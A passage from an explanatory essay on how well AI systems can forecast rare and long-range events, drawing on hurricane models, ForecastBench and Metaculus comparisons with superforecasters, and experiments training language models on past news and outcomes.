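Imagined histories are even harder to check. An AI could work out how the 2008 financial crisis might have gone if the American government had rescued the bank Lehman Brothers, then do the same for a thousand other changes. This could prepare it for situations that no human has faced. But nobody can rerun 2008 to test its answers, and a mistaken belief about how banks behave would affect every one of them.

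*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves a limit on what records alone can reveal about rare events. Suppose an AI has sorted every past crisis into types and has to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a type it has never seen. No method can estimate that chance to within a fixed percentage of its true value for every possible pattern of events. The AI might estimate one in 1,000 when the truth is one in 100, and nothing in its records would reveal the error. This is true even if events are independent and their probabilities never change, which would make the task easier than it is in the real world. To do better, the AI has to know something about how the events come about.

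### Where physical laws supply the missing knowledge

Chemistry can supply some of that knowledge for roofs. As a rule of thumb, many chemical reactions run about twice as fast for every 10°C rise in temperature. A laboratory that keeps a sealant at 60°C instead of 20°C may therefore age it 16 times as fast (2⁴), so ten years of chemical ageing would take about seven and a half months. The test gives an early indication of how well the roof will last, but it can't predict other damage, such as a tenant drilling through the seal.

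Hurricanes show how well an AI can predict new events that follow physical laws. Everyone in a hurricane's path experiences the same event, and no two hurricanes follow the same track. Yet Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which learned from records of past weather, has matched or beaten the leading models that calculate storms' paths from physical equations.

The model could predict storms it had never seen because air and water behave the same way in every storm. An AI can learn much of the same physics from ordinary weather, which is abundant. It can also test its forecasts on several storms a season and see the results within days.

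A market crash offers far less of this. People who calmly hold shares for years may sell everything in an afternoon, so calm years reveal little about how they will behave in a crash. Medicine is in between. Blood clots by the same chemistry in every patient, so an AI that understood the chemistry could work out a good deal about an injury it had never seen.

### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting tests show how well AI can predict events, including political and economic ones that don't follow simple laws. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes some questions from data series such as share prices and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.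 The best system, from the company Cassi AI, scored higher than the superforecasters' median forecast on the prediction-market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events.

On the forecasting scale Harford explains, someone who answered 50% to everything would score 50, and someone who was always certain and always right would score 100. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best AI 68.8 and an ordinary person 62.8. You would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that later happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that didn't. AI has matched the best people at this task, but even they are often unsure.

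One weakness of the comparison is that superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty between their questions and the AI's. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that beating a fixed human score from 2024 isn't the same as beating people who are forecasting now. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute itself says that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

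*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines ForecastBench, which shows forecasters the current market price, already a good forecast. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough settled market questions had done worse than the price. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, no AI or human had demonstrably beaten the price.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids a dated baseline by giving people and AI bots the same questions in the same season. Its ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead had fallen to 0.26 points by summer, far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

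Among the bots, small teams of good forecasters got the best results, and adding many more bots didn't help. Metaculus reports that in spring, the best bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.51 points and teams of two to ten bots trailed by around two, but teams of 30 or more did clearly worse than the small teams. In summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. The large teams included many weak bots, so correlation between the bots only partly explains their worse results.

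In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest that was open to the public. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to competing with the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.

These results suggest that an AI could forecast well without having lived through many recessions, because the bots got their skill by reading about the past and searching for recent news. But most of the questions concern the next few weeks or months, such as when Metaculus asked in spring how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. A chief executive deciding whether to build a factory needs to know about the next ten years.

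Skilled forecasters can see further ahead. Sotala reports that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other contestants predicted events 100 days away. He also describes a thought experiment by Kahneman and Klein, who ask how the twentieth century would have gone if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been conceived as girls. It would surely have gone differently, but no forecaster, however skilled, could have predicted how.

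### Practising on questions that already have answers

An AI can avoid some of the wait for outcomes by practising on past events that it hasn't read about. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,120 questions about events such as elections and company announcements. The model read only news published before each question's cutoff date and gave a probability. The training algorithm then rewarded it according to what had happened. The forecasts covered seven months of news, but training didn't have to wait for any of the outcomes.

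They measured the results with the Brier score, which for each question is

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. On 293 later questions from Metaculus, training improved the average from 0.247 to 0.179, or 27%. The trained model also beat an untrained one seven times its size.

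Turtel and colleagues also asked the untrained model each question seven times and took the median answer. This improved the score by only 3% on the Metaculus questions and made it 2% worse on another set of 500 questions. All seven answers came from the same weights and the same news articles, so they tended to share the same mistakes. Training the model on outcomes helped far more than taking the median.

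A harder experiment gave less encouraging results. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small model on 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with outcomes seven to 90 days away, and let it search for its own evidence. They chose questions that the market hadn't settled and hid the market price. The trained model scored 0.254 on new questions, where lower is better. That was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and clearly ahead of three other large models. But a forecaster who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than all five models.

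When Afifi and colleagues showed the models the market price, their scores improved to between 0.186 and 0.215, but none reliably beat the price itself, which scored 0.189. The thousands of people betting on Polymarket evidently knew things that the models couldn't find or didn't weigh properly. None of the large models was among the best of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. An older paper, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), points the other way. It reports that simulated Polymarket bets based on a group of seven trained forecasts made a profit of $52, a 10% return. The profit was small, and simulated bets don't move the price as real ones can.

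Extending this training to ten-year forecasts would be hard. Both recent experiments used only events that happened after the model's original training data ended, because a model that has read about an outcome can remember it instead of predicting it. Search results can also reveal the outcome, because search engines sometimes misdate articles, as *AI forecasting in 2026* warns. To practise ten-year forecasts, a company would need a model that had read nothing from the past ten years. It could train one on older text, but a century of history contains only ten separate ten-year periods. Thousands of companies rose and fell in each period, but their outcomes aren't independent because they all went through the same wars and recessions.

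### Predicting the effect of a decision

Senior professionals usually need to know what will happen if they act. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to believed that AI was still worse at them than superforecasters, and a new test is under way.

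Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Companies that close factories often see their sales fall afterwards, but many closed the factories because sales were already falling. A chief executive wants to know what effect the closure itself would have. To estimate that, an AI could compare companies that were alike in ten relevant ways, such as debt and age. If each of the ten is a yes or no, there are 1,024 combinations to consider, which is far too many for a person but manageable for an AI. The estimate would still be wrong if an eleventh factor mattered and nobody had recorded it.

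To measure this skill, researchers need events they can replay. Alexander reports that the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, then repeat this until they know the full range of outcomes. This lets them score forecasts about causes, which nobody can do for a real election. Freeciv is much simpler than a real economy, so the results will be better evidence of the extra difficulty of causal questions over ordinary ones than of how well AI would advise a government.

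Alexander notes that forecasting methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail for AI progress, as the wrong forecasts about AI in mathematics showed. Forecasters had many years of AI progress to study, but little in those years resembled what came next. The arrival of superintelligent AI would be a similarly unfamiliar event for every profession, and a lawyer or fund manager with 30 years' experience would never have worked through one either.
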